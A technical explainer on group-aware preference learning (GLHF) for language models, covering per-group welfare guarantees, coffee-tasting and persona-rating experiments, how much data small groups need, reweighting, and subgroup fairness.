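As before, there is one prompt, a list of m candidate responses, a reference lottery and a KL limit τ. The developer lists K groups that together include everyone. For each group k, the algorithm stores a lottery π_k, which starts at the reference, and a weight w_k, which starts at 1/K. A user receives the mixture

π = (sum of s_k w_k π_k) / (sum of s_k w_k),

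where both sums run over the groups that the user belongs to, and s_k is a step size that starts at 1/2. Someone who belongs to only one group simply gets that group's lottery. Any mixture of permitted lotteries is also within the KL limit.

Each training round uses one new user:

1. Compute the mixture π for this user's groups.
2. Draw one response from π and a second at random from the others, and ask the user to choose.
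3. Score the responses. The winner gets π(loser)/(π(winner) + π(loser)), the loser gets −π(winner)/(π(winner) + π(loser)), and every other response gets 0.
4. For each of the user's groups, compute r_k, the average score under that group's lottery, and multiply the group's weight by 1 + s_k r_k.
5. In each of those groups' lotteries, multiply every response's probability by e^(h_k × its score), where h_k is a second step size, and rescale. If the result exceeds the KL limit, move it back towards the reference until it meets the limit.

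Groups that the user does not belong to stay as they are. The algorithm doesn't need to know β or the group shares.

The scoring rule gives a response more credit for beating one that the policy serves often, and it corrects for how the algorithm picks pairs. A response's average score over all the pairs that could come up is proportional to its winning margin against the mixture, which is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing.

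The final policy is the average of the policies at the start of each round. To answer a new user, the system can pick a past round at random and draw from the mixture that the round's weights and lotteries give for the user's groups. This works even if nobody in training belonged to the same combination of groups.

### A round by hand

This example uses responses A, B and C from the running example, and the groups are people over 55 and people in Brazil. Each group has a weight of 0.5, the reference gives the three responses equally often, and the KL limit is 0.5. The example keeps the arithmetic simple by holding the step sizes at their starting values, 1/2 for the weights and 1 for the lotteries. The next user is a 60-year-old in Brazil, who belongs to both groups.

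The over-55s' lottery is currently 60% A, 10% B and 30% C, and the Brazilians' is 20% A, 50% B and 30% C. Weighting the two equally gives this user a mixture of 40% A, 30% B and 30% C. The algorithm draws A from the mixture and then B from the other two, and the user picks B. B's score is 0.4/0.7, or 0.571, and A's is −0.3/0.7, or −0.429.

The over-55s' lottery therefore scores 0.1 × 0.571 − 0.6 × 0.429 = −0.20, and the Brazilian lottery scores 0.5 × 0.571 − 0.2 × 0.429 = 0.20. The mixture scores 0.3 × 0.571 − 0.4 × 0.429 = 0. The weights become 0.5 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.45 and 0.5 × (1 + 0.10) = 0.55.

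For the lotteries, B's probability is multiplied by e^0.571, or 1.77, and A's by e^(−0.429), or 0.65. Rescaling gives the last row of the table.

| | Over 55 | In Brazil | Users in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery before (A, B, C) | 60%, 10%, 30% | 20%, 50%, 30% | 40%, 30%, 30% |
| Score | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Weight after | 0.45 | 0.55 | |
| Lottery after (A, B, C) | 45%, 20%, 35% | 10%, 67%, 23% | 26%, 46%, 28% |

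Both new lotteries are within the KL limit. C's probability rises in the over-55 lottery even though nobody compared it, because its score of 0 is above that lottery's average of −0.20. The answer also affects people over 55 outside Brazil, who now get A 45% of the time instead of 60%. If they prefer A, their own comparisons will raise its probability again, while the weights shift to give older Brazilians more of the Brazilian lottery.

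In a real run, the step sizes shrink as evidence accumulates. If this had been the Brazilian group's first comparison, the step size for its lottery would have fallen from 1 to 0.78, and after 100 similar comparisons it would be 0.12. Each group has its own step sizes, so the weight and lottery of a group that has rarely come up still adjust quickly. Whenever a step size falls, the update pulls the group's weight or lottery slightly back towards its starting value, which keeps earlier rounds from counting too much.

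### Why no rival wins by much

The proof shows that no permitted lottery, served to everyone, would beat the trained policy by much in a vote within any listed group. In each round, a rival lottery's advantage over the served mixture has two parts:

(rival's score − group lottery's score) + (group lottery's score − mixture's score).

The mixture's score is always zero, as in the example. A lottery's total score over the rounds that involve a group therefore measures its total advantage over what that group's members received. The algorithm only has to keep both parts small.

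The weights limit how far a group's lottery can outscore the mixture. Because the mixture scores zero, the gains and losses in weight cancel exactly, and the weights in the example still add up to 1. Suppose the Brazilian lottery went on scoring 0.20 in every round. Its weight would grow by 10% each time and would pass 1 in the eighth round, which is impossible while the total stays at 1. What happens instead is that the lottery takes over the mixture, and it can't outscore a mixture that consists almost entirely of itself. (Changes in step size let the total weight grow a little, to at most about 5 after 3,000 rounds, but only the logarithm of this number enters the bound.)

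The updates to a group's lottery limit how far a rival can outscore it. The lottery starts at the reference and the rival is within the limit, so the KL divergence from the rival to the group's lottery starts at no more than τ. Each time the rival scores higher, the update moves the lottery towards it, and the divergence falls by roughly h_k times the difference in scores. Divergence can't fall below zero, so the rival's total advantage is at most about τ/h_k, plus an error term that grows with the step size.

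Small steps make the error terms small but the other terms large. If the step size shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the accumulated squared scores, both kinds of term grow only as fast as the square root of the number of comparisons from the group. The advantage per comparison, called the average regret, therefore shrinks towards zero.

This covers the users who took part in training. It extends to new users because the algorithm fixes each round's policy before it meets that round's user, so every comparison is a fair test of a policy on someone it has not learned from. With high probability, the following holds for every listed group and every permitted lottery at once:

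rival's chance of winning − rival's chance of losing ≤ ε_k.

If ε_k is 0.02, for example, no permitted lottery would win more than 51% of the votes in group k. The error ε_k shrinks as training continues, but more slowly for small groups.

### The guarantee for each group

Brodkey and colleagues turn this result about votes into one about welfare by applying the linear bounds of Gölz and colleagues within each group. The bounds hold for each user separately, so they still hold when members of one group receive different lotteries. Taking the group's best permitted lottery as the rival gives

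−ε_k/2 ≤ steep × W_k(π) − shallow × W_k^max,

W_k(π) ≥ (shallow/steep) × W_k^max − ε_k/(2 × steep).

At β = 4, steep is 1 and shallow is 0.48, so with enough data every listed group gets at least 48% of its benchmark. NLHF guarantees that share only to the population as a whole.

No algorithm can guarantee a better factor when group membership is unrelated to preferences. Suppose a developer groups users by whether they were born on an odd or even date, and the users' utilities follow the coin-toss construction of Gölz and colleagues. Whichever pairs the algorithm chooses, every comparison is still a fair coin toss within each group, so the group labels do not help it find the best response.

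The guarantee covers only the listed groups. Older Brazilians receive a blend of two lotteries, each of which also has to suit other people. If they had a distinct preference, such as for C, the algorithm could satisfy both listed groups without serving older Brazilians well. Listing them as a third group would extend the guarantee to them.

### Groups whose members agree

A guarantee of 48% is weak for a group whose members all want the same thing. The proof can do better by measuring utility downwards from each user's favourite response instead of upwards from zero. Comparisons depend only on differences in utility, so the same linear bounds apply to these shortfalls:

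−ε_k/2 ≤ steep × (average shortfall under the group's best lottery) − shallow × (average shortfall under the policy).

The first shortfall is the group's residual loss, Res_k. The second is Res_k plus the welfare that the group loses relative to its benchmark. Rearranging gives

W_k^max − W_k(π) ≤ (steep/shallow − 1) × Res_k + ε_k/(2 × shallow).

At β = 4, this means a loss of at most 1.07 × Res_k + 1.04 × ε_k. With unlimited data, a group with a benchmark of 0.90 and a residual loss of 0.05 would lose at most 0.054, so its distortion would be at most 1.06. The new bound is tighter than the general one whenever the residual loss is below 48% of the benchmark.

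In the running example, with known groups and a loose KL limit, both residual losses are zero, and GLHF approaches a welfare of 1 for both groups.

Residual loss also includes whatever the group loses because of the KL limit. In the earlier example where a tight limit held the minority's benchmark to 0.33, the minority's residual loss is 0.67 even though its members agree completely. The sharper bound allows a loss of 0.72, which is more than the minority's entire benchmark, so only the general guarantee of about 0.16 remains.

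### Four coffees

The first experiment used ratings from a public tasting. In 2023, the coffee company Cometeer shipped 5,000 kits of frozen coffee across the United States, according to Maven Analytics' *Great American Coffee Taste Test*. People prepared the same four coffees at home and rated them blind while following a livestream by the coffee expert James Hoffmann. The coffees were a medium roast, a dark roast and two light roasts, one of them fermented and fruity.

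Brodkey and colleagues used the 3,744 people who had rated all four coffees. They converted the 1-to-5 ratings into utilities from 0 to 1, set aside 375 people to help choose the groups, and kept the other 3,369 for the experiment. The groups were everyone, people aged 45 and over (483), women (759), people who rated their own coffee expertise at 4 or less out of 10 (815), people with children (767) and people who mainly worked from home (1,424).

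The researchers generated one comparison from each training respondent's ratings. In the main runs, the higher-rated coffee always won, and a coin toss settled ties. The reference served all four coffees equally often, and the KL limit of 0.5 allowed a lottery to serve any one coffee at most about 73% of the time. The researchers trained on nine tenths of the people and tested on the rest, using 100 different splits with 50 training runs each. In every run, they divided each group's benchmark in the test data by the welfare the group received and recorded the highest ratio.

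This worst-group distortion averaged 1.08 for GLHF and 1.28 for NLHF, so the worst-served group got roughly 93% of its benchmark under GLHF and 78% under NLHF. The difference in distortion was 0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.25. A version of GLHF with everyone in a single group scored 1.25, so most of the improvement came from using the group labels.

The untrained lottery, which served each coffee a quarter of the time, scored 1.12. Training without group labels therefore left the worst-served group worse off than no training. It raised average welfare slightly but made several groups worse off. Distortion for the whole population was 1.005 under NLHF and 0.992 under GLHF, a difference that a developer looking only at the average could easily overlook.

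Other analyses of the tasting suggest why this happened. *Think You Know Your Favorite Coffee?* (Cometeer, 2023) reports that most men chose light roasts, while women preferred medium and darker roasts and people over 65 preferred darker ones. *An Analysis of James Hoffman’s ‘The Great American Coffee Taste Test’* (Ziebert, 2023) reports that 62% of participants were male and 74% were between 25 and 44. People with little coffee expertise tended to choose the medium or dark roast, while nearly half of those who rated themselves 7 or higher chose the fermented coffee. A shared lottery that follows the majority will therefore probably move towards the light roasts. The three groups that did worst under NLHF relative to GLHF were people aged 45 and over, people with less expertise, and women.

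Loosening the KL limit increased worst-group distortion for NLHF, as described earlier, but reduced it for GLHF. As the limit rose from 0.05 to 1, GLHF's distortion fell from 1.11 to 1.07, measured against the same benchmark throughout.

### Six answers about the sky

The second experiment used text but no human ratings. Brodkey and colleagues wrote six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" Four were correct and varied in technical detail and style. The other two were wrong, one a folk tale and the other a plain claim that the sky reflects the oceans.

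Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rated each answer from 1 to 10 while playing one of sixteen personas. The personas combined two age ranges, two levels of education, a technical or nontechnical background, and a taste for direct or expressive writing. The researchers collected 104 ratings of each answer for every persona. They built each artificial respondent from one persona's ratings, picking one at random for each answer. They set some of these respondents aside to choose the groups, which left 1,497.

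A fixed rule selected the four groups whose ratings differed most from the overall pattern and one group with more typical ratings. These were people with nontechnical backgrounds, people with very technical backgrounds, people who liked expressive writing, people who liked direct writing, and university graduates. A sixth group included everyone.

GLHF's worst-group distortion averaged 1.07, compared with 1.36 for NLHF. The untrained lottery did much worse here, at 1.74, partly because it gave a wrong answer a third of the time. GLHF gave members of the same group different lotteries, which brought its distortion below 1 for the whole population, university graduates and those who liked expressive writing.

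The researchers repeated both experiments with noisy choices that followed the Bradley–Terry model. The table gives the mean worst-group distortion.

| Study and choices | GLHF | GLHF, one group | NLHF | Untrained lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, no noise | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Coffee, β = 4 | 1.09 | 1.23 | 1.27 | 1.12 |
| Answers, no noise | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.74 |
| Answers, β = 4 | 1.06 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.74 |

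In these runs, GLHF chose which pairs to compare, while NLHF learned from random pairs. At β = 4, when GLHF learned from the same comparisons as NLHF, it scored 1.11 for the coffees and 1.10 for the answers, still well ahead of NLHF. But with very noisy choices (β = 1/2 or 1), this version did slightly worse than the untrained lottery, which serves the four coffees equally often.

### How far the results carry

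The theory guarantees nothing for the main runs, which had no noise apart from ties, because the distortion bound grows without limit as β does. At β = 4 the limiting bound is 2.07, and GLHF did far better. But with about 3,000 comparisons, the error term ε_k is too large for the theorem to guarantee anything for the smaller coffee groups. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can work well where the proof doesn't apply, but they don't show that the proof explains the results.

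The choice of groups probably made the gains look larger than they would be for typical groups. For the coffee study, Brodkey and colleagues picked the groups by judgement, partly because some disagreed with the population, and they had explored the data before setting a sample aside. They call both studies exploratory, and their intervals do not account for the choice of groups. However, GLHF had lower distortion than NLHF in all six groups of each study, including the more typical ones.

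Distortion also depends on the researchers' assumptions that the lowest rating means zero utility and that an increase from 1 to 2 adds as much utility as an increase from 4 to 5.

The model-generated ratings are harder to interpret. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared models' predictions of survey answers with real people's answers in four datasets. The predictions tracked the average answer to each question but explained only 2% to 11% of how individuals differed from that average. In three of the datasets, they also varied much less than the human answers. If the same is true of the ratings here, the artificial respondents agree with one another more than real people would, which makes it easier for one lottery to suit a whole group.

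Models can also get the differences between groups wrong. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites evidence that generated survey answers can misrepresent how opinions vary across a population and its subgroups. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that groups whose members differ considerably in reality often give very similar answers when a model plays them. That similarity would make GLHF's advantage look too small.

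The ratings in the second experiment may understate some differences between groups and overstate others. Both age groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.996 with the overall pattern, and both education groups' ratings had correlations above 0.98. Real people of different ages and education might differ more. The groups based on writing style differed a good deal, but the prompts had told the model which style each persona liked.

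Neither experiment compared GLHF with another method that uses group labels. In the second, the five subgroups divide the respondents into only eight combinations, with about 170 training respondents in each. Running NLHF separately on each combination would have been practical and might have done as well. GLHF's advantage should be clearer when there are too many combinations to run NLHF on each one.

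Both experiments also involved a single choice from a short fixed list, whereas a chatbot has to answer many different prompts with open-ended text. The final policy averages thousands of saved policies. With four coffees and six groups, each saved policy is a few dozen numbers, but for a language model each could be a full copy of the network. A developer would need to compress them into one model, and the guarantee might not hold for the compressed model.

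## How many comparisons the smallest group needs

With about 3,000 comparisons in the coffee study, GLHF's error term was too large for the theorem to guarantee anything to the smaller groups. Each of those groups supplied less than half of the comparisons. A developer who samples users at random needs about n/p users to hear from n members of a group with share p. Reaching 1,000 members takes about 7,100 users if the group's share is 14%, and about 100,000 if it is 1%.

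### Why halving the error takes four times the data

Suppose the developer wants to know how often minority members choose C over A. An estimate from n members has a standard error of at most 0.5/√n, which is 0.05 for 100 members and 0.025 for 400. A random sample of T users includes about T × p minority members, so the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(Tp). In *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026) treat T × p as a group's effective sample size. Their method reaches this rate for every listed group at once, apart from logarithmic factors.

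In general, no method can do better. Suppose members of a group choose A over B either 51% or 49% of the time, and everyone else behaves identically in both cases. Only the group's own comparisons help to tell the cases apart. The KL divergence between the two possible patterns of choice is 0.02 × log(0.51/0.49), or 0.0008, for each member. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the chances of picking the wrong favourite in the two cases add up to at least

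1 − √(0.0008n/2).

With 625 members, the divergence is 0.5, so every method is wrong at least a quarter of the time in one of the cases. If the rates were 50.5% and 49.5%, each member would add a quarter as much to the divergence, so the same error bound would hold with 2,500 members.

Sun and colleagues use this kind of argument to show that overlapping groups can create a toss-up even when each group has a clear favourite. Using the earlier groups, suppose a quarter of users are over 55, live outside Brazil and always choose A. Another quarter are younger Brazilians, who always choose B. The other half are Brazilians over 55, who choose B either 51% or 49% of the time. Over-55s as a whole then prefer A by about two to one, and Brazilians as a whole prefer B by about the same margin. But the policy also has to serve the older Brazilians, who belong to both groups, and if it gets their slight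 preference wrong, one of the two groups falls short of its benchmark.

The number of groups matters much less than their size. Sun and colleagues prove that when overlapping groups share data, having many groups multiplies the data needed only by the logarithm of their number, and that no method can always avoid this factor. In their example, users have many yes-or-no traits but only one affects preferences, so the learner has to find it. Learning each combination of memberships separately can instead multiply the data needed by the number of groups. For 100 groups, that is a factor of 100 rather than about 5, ignoring constants.

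These are worst cases, in which people are nearly undecided. When preferences are clear, much less data is enough. At β = 4, minority members in the running example choose B over C 83% of the time, so a majority vote among five of them picks B 96% of the time. Ardeshir and colleagues show that if every group has a rule that predicts its members perfectly, the error falls roughly as 1/(Tp) instead of 1/√(Tp). Sun and colleagues get the same fast rate under weaker conditions, such as when one rule beats every alternative by a clear margin within every combination of memberships. Their algorithm does not need to know which groups meet the condition.

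### The GLHF bound for the coffee study

In the GLHF theorem, ε_k caps the lead (chance of winning minus chance of losing) that any permitted lottery can have over the trained policy in group k. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every group with

ε_k = 8√(RH/(T p_k)) + 8RH/(T p_k),

H = τ + log(K × (1 + ½ log(T + 1))) + log(2K/δ).

T is the number of comparisons, one per user, and K is the number of groups. With m responses, R is m − 1 if the algorithm chooses which pairs to compare as it learns. The term containing log(T + 1) comes from the shrinking step sizes and barely grows as T increases.

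| Quantity | Coffee study | Effect on the comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest group share, p_k | 14.3% | Halving it doubles them |
| Responses, m | 4 | They grow in proportion to m − 1 |
| Groups, K | 6 | 600 groups would take about 1.9 times as many |
| Chance of failure, δ | 5% | 0.1% would take about 1.4 times as many |
| KL limit, τ | 0.5 | Removing it would take about 1.1 times as many |

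The bound depends on the logarithm of K because the failure probability has to cover all the groups together. A looser KL limit raises the bound because it permits more rival lotteries, and the policy has to perform well against all of them.

In the coffee study, each training run used about 3,032 people, of whom about 435 were aged 45 or over. H is then 9.38 and RH is 28.2, so

ε_k = 8 × √(28.2/435) + 8 × 28.2/435 ≈ 2.04 + 0.52 = 2.55.

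This bound is vacuous, because even a lottery that won every vote would have a lead of only 1. For the whole population the bound is 0.85, which still allows a rival to win 92% of the votes.

Reducing the error for the older group to 0.1, so that no rival wins more than 55% of the votes, raises H slightly to 9.86. The theorem then requires about 194,000 members of the group, which means recruiting about 1.35 million random users. If the smallest group made up 1% of users, a developer would need about 19.7 million. Chatbot Arena's 240,000 votes in January 2024 would have included about 2,400 from such a group. The theorem also covers only one prompt, so a developer would need as many comparisons again for the next prompt, unless people's answers to one help predict their preferences on the other.

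The true requirement is probably far smaller than 194,000. The Pinsker argument rules out an error of 0.1 only when there are about six members or fewer. The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate as the group or the error shrinks, but their values are very far apart. Most of the 194,000 comes from H and the constant 8, which is squared. GLHF's good results in the coffee experiment also suggest that the upper bound is much higher than necessary for data like these.

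### What the error costs in welfare

An error of ε_k in the votes can lower a group's guaranteed welfare by up to 2ε_k/β. When β is small, people choose almost at random, so a large difference in welfare produces only a small lead in the votes. For example, at β = 0.5, a response that is better by 0.4 for everyone wins 55% of the time. The table gives the guarantee for a group with a benchmark of 1 and an error of 0.1.

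| β | Guaranteed welfare with unlimited data | Loss from the error | Guaranteed welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.22 |

Unreliable choices therefore improve the guarantee in the long run, but reaching it takes many more comparisons. Keeping the loss at 0.05 when β is 1 requires an error of 0.025, and so about sixteen times as many comparisons as when β is 4.

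The experiments show a similar effect. At β = 0.5, the distortion bound with unlimited data is 1.02, the lowest of any setting Brodkey and colleagues tried. But when GLHF learned from randomly chosen pairs, its worst-group distortion at β = 0.5 was 1.13 for the coffees and 1.53 for the answers about the sky. With no noise, the figures were 1.09 and 1.10.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

GLHF can learn from pairs picked at random (passive querying) or draw one response in each pair from its current policy (active querying). With active querying, more of the comparisons involve responses that users are likely to receive. The bound for passive querying includes the number of possible pairs, m(m − 1)/2, and the bound for active querying has m − 1 instead. Passive querying therefore needs m/2 times as much data for the same guarantee, which is twice as much for four coffees and 50 times for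 100 responses.

| Study, no noise | Passive | Active | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1.091 | 1.080 | 0.012 (0.007 to 0.017) |
| Answers | 1.099 | 1.070 | 0.029 (0.026 to 0.033) |

The figures are mean worst-group distortion. In both studies, the difference between active and passive querying is much smaller than GLHF's lead over NLHF. In the second study, active querying reached 1.098 after 674 comparisons, and passive querying finished at about the same level after roughly 1,350. In the coffee study, active querying was not consistently ahead early in training. Neither study had enough responses to test the larger savings that the bound suggests for long lists.

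Active querying is also harder to carry out. Each question depends on the answers before it, so a developer can't ask everyone at once or reuse a dataset that someone else has collected.

### Other promises need different amounts of data

GLHF adapts multi-group learning to comparisons. Several results from 2026 show how much data multi-group learning needs in its original setting, prediction. Multicalibration, which requires accurate probabilities within every group, needs more data. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

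| Goal | Data needed for error ε | Halving ε multiplies the data by |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-group learning, if every group has a perfect rule | 1/ε | 2 |
| Multi-group learning in general | 1/ε² | 4 |
| Multicalibration for an average | 1/ε³ | 8 |
| Multicalibration for an average and the spread around it | 1/ε⁴ | 16 |
| Multicalibration for an average, variance and skewness | 1/ε⁵ | 32 |

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves the bound in the third row. Calibration without groups needs only about 1/ε² observations, since a developer can predict the overall average for everyone. The proof constructs groups for which predicting the average fails, so the learner has to estimate the outcome separately in about 1/ε situations, with about 1/ε² observations for each. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026)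 extends the argument to several linked quantities, such as the average length of a hospital stay and how much stays vary around that average. Each additional quantity multiplies the number of situations by 1/ε.

The third row assumes that the list of groups can grow as the target error shrinks. If the list is fixed at K groups, the developer can estimate every combination of memberships separately, which takes about 2^K/ε² observations. With six groups, this is 64/ε², which is less than 1/ε³ once ε is below 1/64.

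Limits on computation can raise the requirement further. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, studies learners that can search a large class of groups only by running an ordinary training routine. These learners need about d/ε³ observations, where d measures how rich the class is, while a learner with unlimited computing power needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε². *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* reports that multi-group learning needs no extra observations under the same restriction.

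These theorems guarantee small groups less than they may appear to. Both papers on multicalibration for an average, and the general result in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning*, weight a group's error by its share, p. A group with a 1% share can then contribute at most 0.01, so a total error of 0.01 guarantees nothing about the error within that group. To get an error of ε within the group, the developer has to aim for a weighted error of p × ε. In multi-group learning, the data needed then grows as 1/(p²ε²), a further factor of 100 for a 1% group. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning* also gives an algorithm for users who each belong to only a few known groups, which avoids this extra factor and needs about 1/(pε²), as GLHF does.

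### Recruiting more people from small groups

The direct remedy is to recruit from each group separately instead of drawing users at random from the whole population. A developer who can find members of a 1% group needs to recruit about 200,000 of them to meet the GLHF bound, instead of questioning 19.7 million people. Recruiting this way does not distort any group's own results if the groups do not overlap and the developer samples at random within each one.

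When groups overlap, recruiting extra people from one group can change the makeup of another. Suppose over-55s outside Brazil, over-55s in Brazil and younger Brazilians each make up a third of users, and the developer recruits Brazilians at twice the normal rate. Half of the users over 55 live in Brazil, but two thirds of the over-55s in the data do. GLHF's guarantee would then apply to an over-55 group with too many Brazilians in it. The developer would have to correct for this with weights, or recruit separately from each combination of groups.

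Recruiting evenly also makes the population average harder to estimate. If half of 1,000 comparisons come from the 20% minority, the developer has to give each majority comparison a weight of 1.6 and each minority comparison 0.4. A common measure of what the weighting costs, which *FOSSIL* (2025) relates to a correction that survey statisticians use, is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

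The effective sample size here is 735, so the developer loses about a quarter of the information about the average. But the minority supplies 500 comparisons instead of 200, which reduces the standard error of its estimate by 37%. This seems a good trade for anyone who cares about both average and worst-group welfare.

### Reweighting the data already collected

When a developer can't recruit more people, the usual alternative is to give the small group's comparisons more weight in training. This changes whose preferences the model fits but adds no information about them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comparisons come from a 1% group, and the developer wants that group to count for half. Its comparisons then get a weight of 50 each and the rest about 0.5. The effective sample size drops from 10,000 to 396, because half of the result depends on 100 comparisons. *Representation Matters* (2021) shows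 more generally that weighting gives the right answer on average, but with high variance when a group is badly under-represented. It also shows that, in some cases, collecting the data in different proportions would give the same answer on average with less variance.

Large weights also make training unstable. If each step uses one randomly chosen comparison, 99 steps in 100 are small and the other is about a hundred times larger. Drawing half the comparisons from each group and giving them all a weight of 1 has the same average effect, with a mean squared weight 25 times lower. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (2020) shows that the higher variance of reweighting makes it hard to find a step size that works. Group robust preference optimization multiplies each update by the inverse of the group's share of the data, so it could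 have this problem when a group is very small.

Resampling also has drawbacks. Discarding data to balance the groups in the example would leave only 200 of the 10,000 comparisons. Repeating the small group's comparisons would keep all the data, but the model would train on each of those 100 answers 99 times as often as on each answer from the larger group, and might memorise them. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reviews mixed evidence from classifiers. In one study of very large networks, discarding majority data lowered the minority's error but reweighting did not. A later study found that the two methods worked about equally well on common benchmarks.

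### Borrowing from other groups

A small group needs less data if its preferences overlap with everyone else's. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses low-rank reward modelling, which learns a handful of basic reward functions from the whole population and represents each person's preferences as a weighted mixture of them. With five basic functions, a newcomer's comparisons only have to determine five weights instead of a whole reward model, so a few comparisons can be enough. *PAFO* (2026) first trains a reward model on everyone's data, which mostly reflects the majority, and then continues training on the minority's comparisons alone.

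Both approaches depend on the shared part being relevant to the small group. If few of the people who shaped the basic functions cared whether an answer was religious, there may be no mixture of those functions that represents a group that cares a lot about this. In that case, more comparisons from that group won't help until the developer retrains the functions. Sharing can also do harm once a group has enough data of its own, as in the *SharedRep-RLHF* mathematics test.

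Unlike ordinary training for the average, maximin training needs data to work out which group is worst off. *SharedRep-RLHF* separates this requirement from the amount of data needed to learn a good policy, which grows as 1/ε².

### Collecting data where the model is failing

Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) show in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* that a developer who can choose which group to sample from as training goes on needs about (d + k)/ε² examples to find a model whose worst-group error is within ε of the lowest possible. Here k is the number of groups and d measures the complexity of the candidate models. If the developer has to fix the samples in advance, the best known methods need about dk/ε². With d = 1,000 and k = 20, that is 1,020/ε² against 20,000/ε². Neither figure depends on the groups' shares of the population.

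The saving arises because testing a model on a group takes far less data than learning one. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, describe a procedure for the case where one model could be right about everybody:

1. Train a model on a mixture of all the groups.
2. Test it on a small sample from each group.
3. Give more weight to the groups where it did badly, and train another model on new data from the new mixture.
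4. After a fixed number of rounds, let the models vote on each prediction.

Each round means waiting for people to answer. When some model is right about everybody, three rounds are enough to reduce the data needed from about dk/ε to d√k/ε, and a number of rounds proportional to log k brings it close to the minimum. When no model is right about everybody, as happens when people disagree, the best method given needs up to about √k rounds.

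Learning from several groups together can take more data than learning from each one separately. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) studies data with limited noise, where learning from one group alone takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε. It proves that learning from k groups together takes at least about k/ε² examples, because the learner has to check that its model is nearly optimal for each group. Learning from each group separately takes about dk/ε, which is less once ε is below roughly 1/d.

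## Who counts as a group

Maximin training, welfare floors and GLHF protect only the groups that a developer has listed or inferred. Users whose group is not among them can do badly even when all of those groups do well.

### Fair to each attribute, unfair to combinations

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, and a classifier that approves only the black men and white women. It approves half of each race and half of each gender, so it looks fair on either attribute alone, but it rejects every black woman and every white man.

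A benchmark promise can fail in the same way. Suppose there are equal numbers of older Brazilians, younger Brazilians, older people elsewhere and younger people elsewhere. Older Brazilians and younger people elsewhere want response A, and everyone else wants B. Each user values their favourite at 1 and the other response at 0, and the model always gives response A.

| Welfare | Over 55 | 55 or under | All ages |
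|---|---|---|---|
| In Brazil | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Outside Brazil | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Everywhere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two age groups and the two country groups each contain equal numbers of users who want A and B, so no single lottery can give any of these groups more than 0.5. If the developer lists only these groups, a policy that gives half of all users nothing still has a distortion of 1 for every listed group. Listing the four combinations of age and country would rule this policy out, because each combination has a benchmark of 1.

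The problem also occurs outside invented examples. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 review, describes a 2019 follow-up study in which common fairness algorithms often passed fairness tests on single attributes but failed on combinations of them.

Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated subgroup among many combinations of attributes is computationally hard in the worst case, though ordinary learning methods often work in practice. They train a classifier through a game in which an auditor repeatedly searches for the subgroup with the largest fairness violation and a learner corrects it. On community crime data with 18 protected attributes, the method roughly equalised false-positive rates across a very large class of subgroups and still produced a useful classifier.

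No list of groups can include every possible subset of users. As Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the people it misclassifies. Likewise, the people who disliked a chatbot's answer always form a badly served group. A developer therefore has to define groups by something other than the outcome.

### How fine the groups should be

Members of smaller groups can agree more closely, which strengthens GLHF's guarantee, but each group supplies less data. In the example above, with β = 4 and unlimited data, GLHF guarantees each age or country group only 0.24. If the developer lists the four combinations of age and country, the guarantee for each approaches 1. But each combination contains half as many users as an age or country group, so the developer must sample twice as many random users to get the same error.

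The sharper bound for groups that agree shows when a split is worthwhile. At β = 4 it is equivalent to

W_k(π) ≥ F_k − 2.07 × Res_k − 1.04 × ε_k,

where F_k is what group k would get if every member received their own favourite. Splitting a group in half leaves the average F_k unchanged and multiplies the error ε_k by about 1.4. The average guarantee therefore improves if the split lowers the average residual loss by more than about 0.21 × ε_k. With an error of 0.1, a reduction of just over 0.02 is enough.

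A developer can include both coarse and fine groups on GLHF's list, such as people over 55 and Brazilians over 55. Adding the smaller group barely changes the larger group's guarantee. The smaller group gets a weak guarantee that improves as more of its members answer.

Defining demographic groups by more traits makes the groups smaller but does not always make their members agree more. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

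### Finding groups that nobody recorded

The trait that matters may also be missing from the data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on everyone's comparisons, which don't record family income, teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out. This slightly helps most users but greatly harms the few who need the money.

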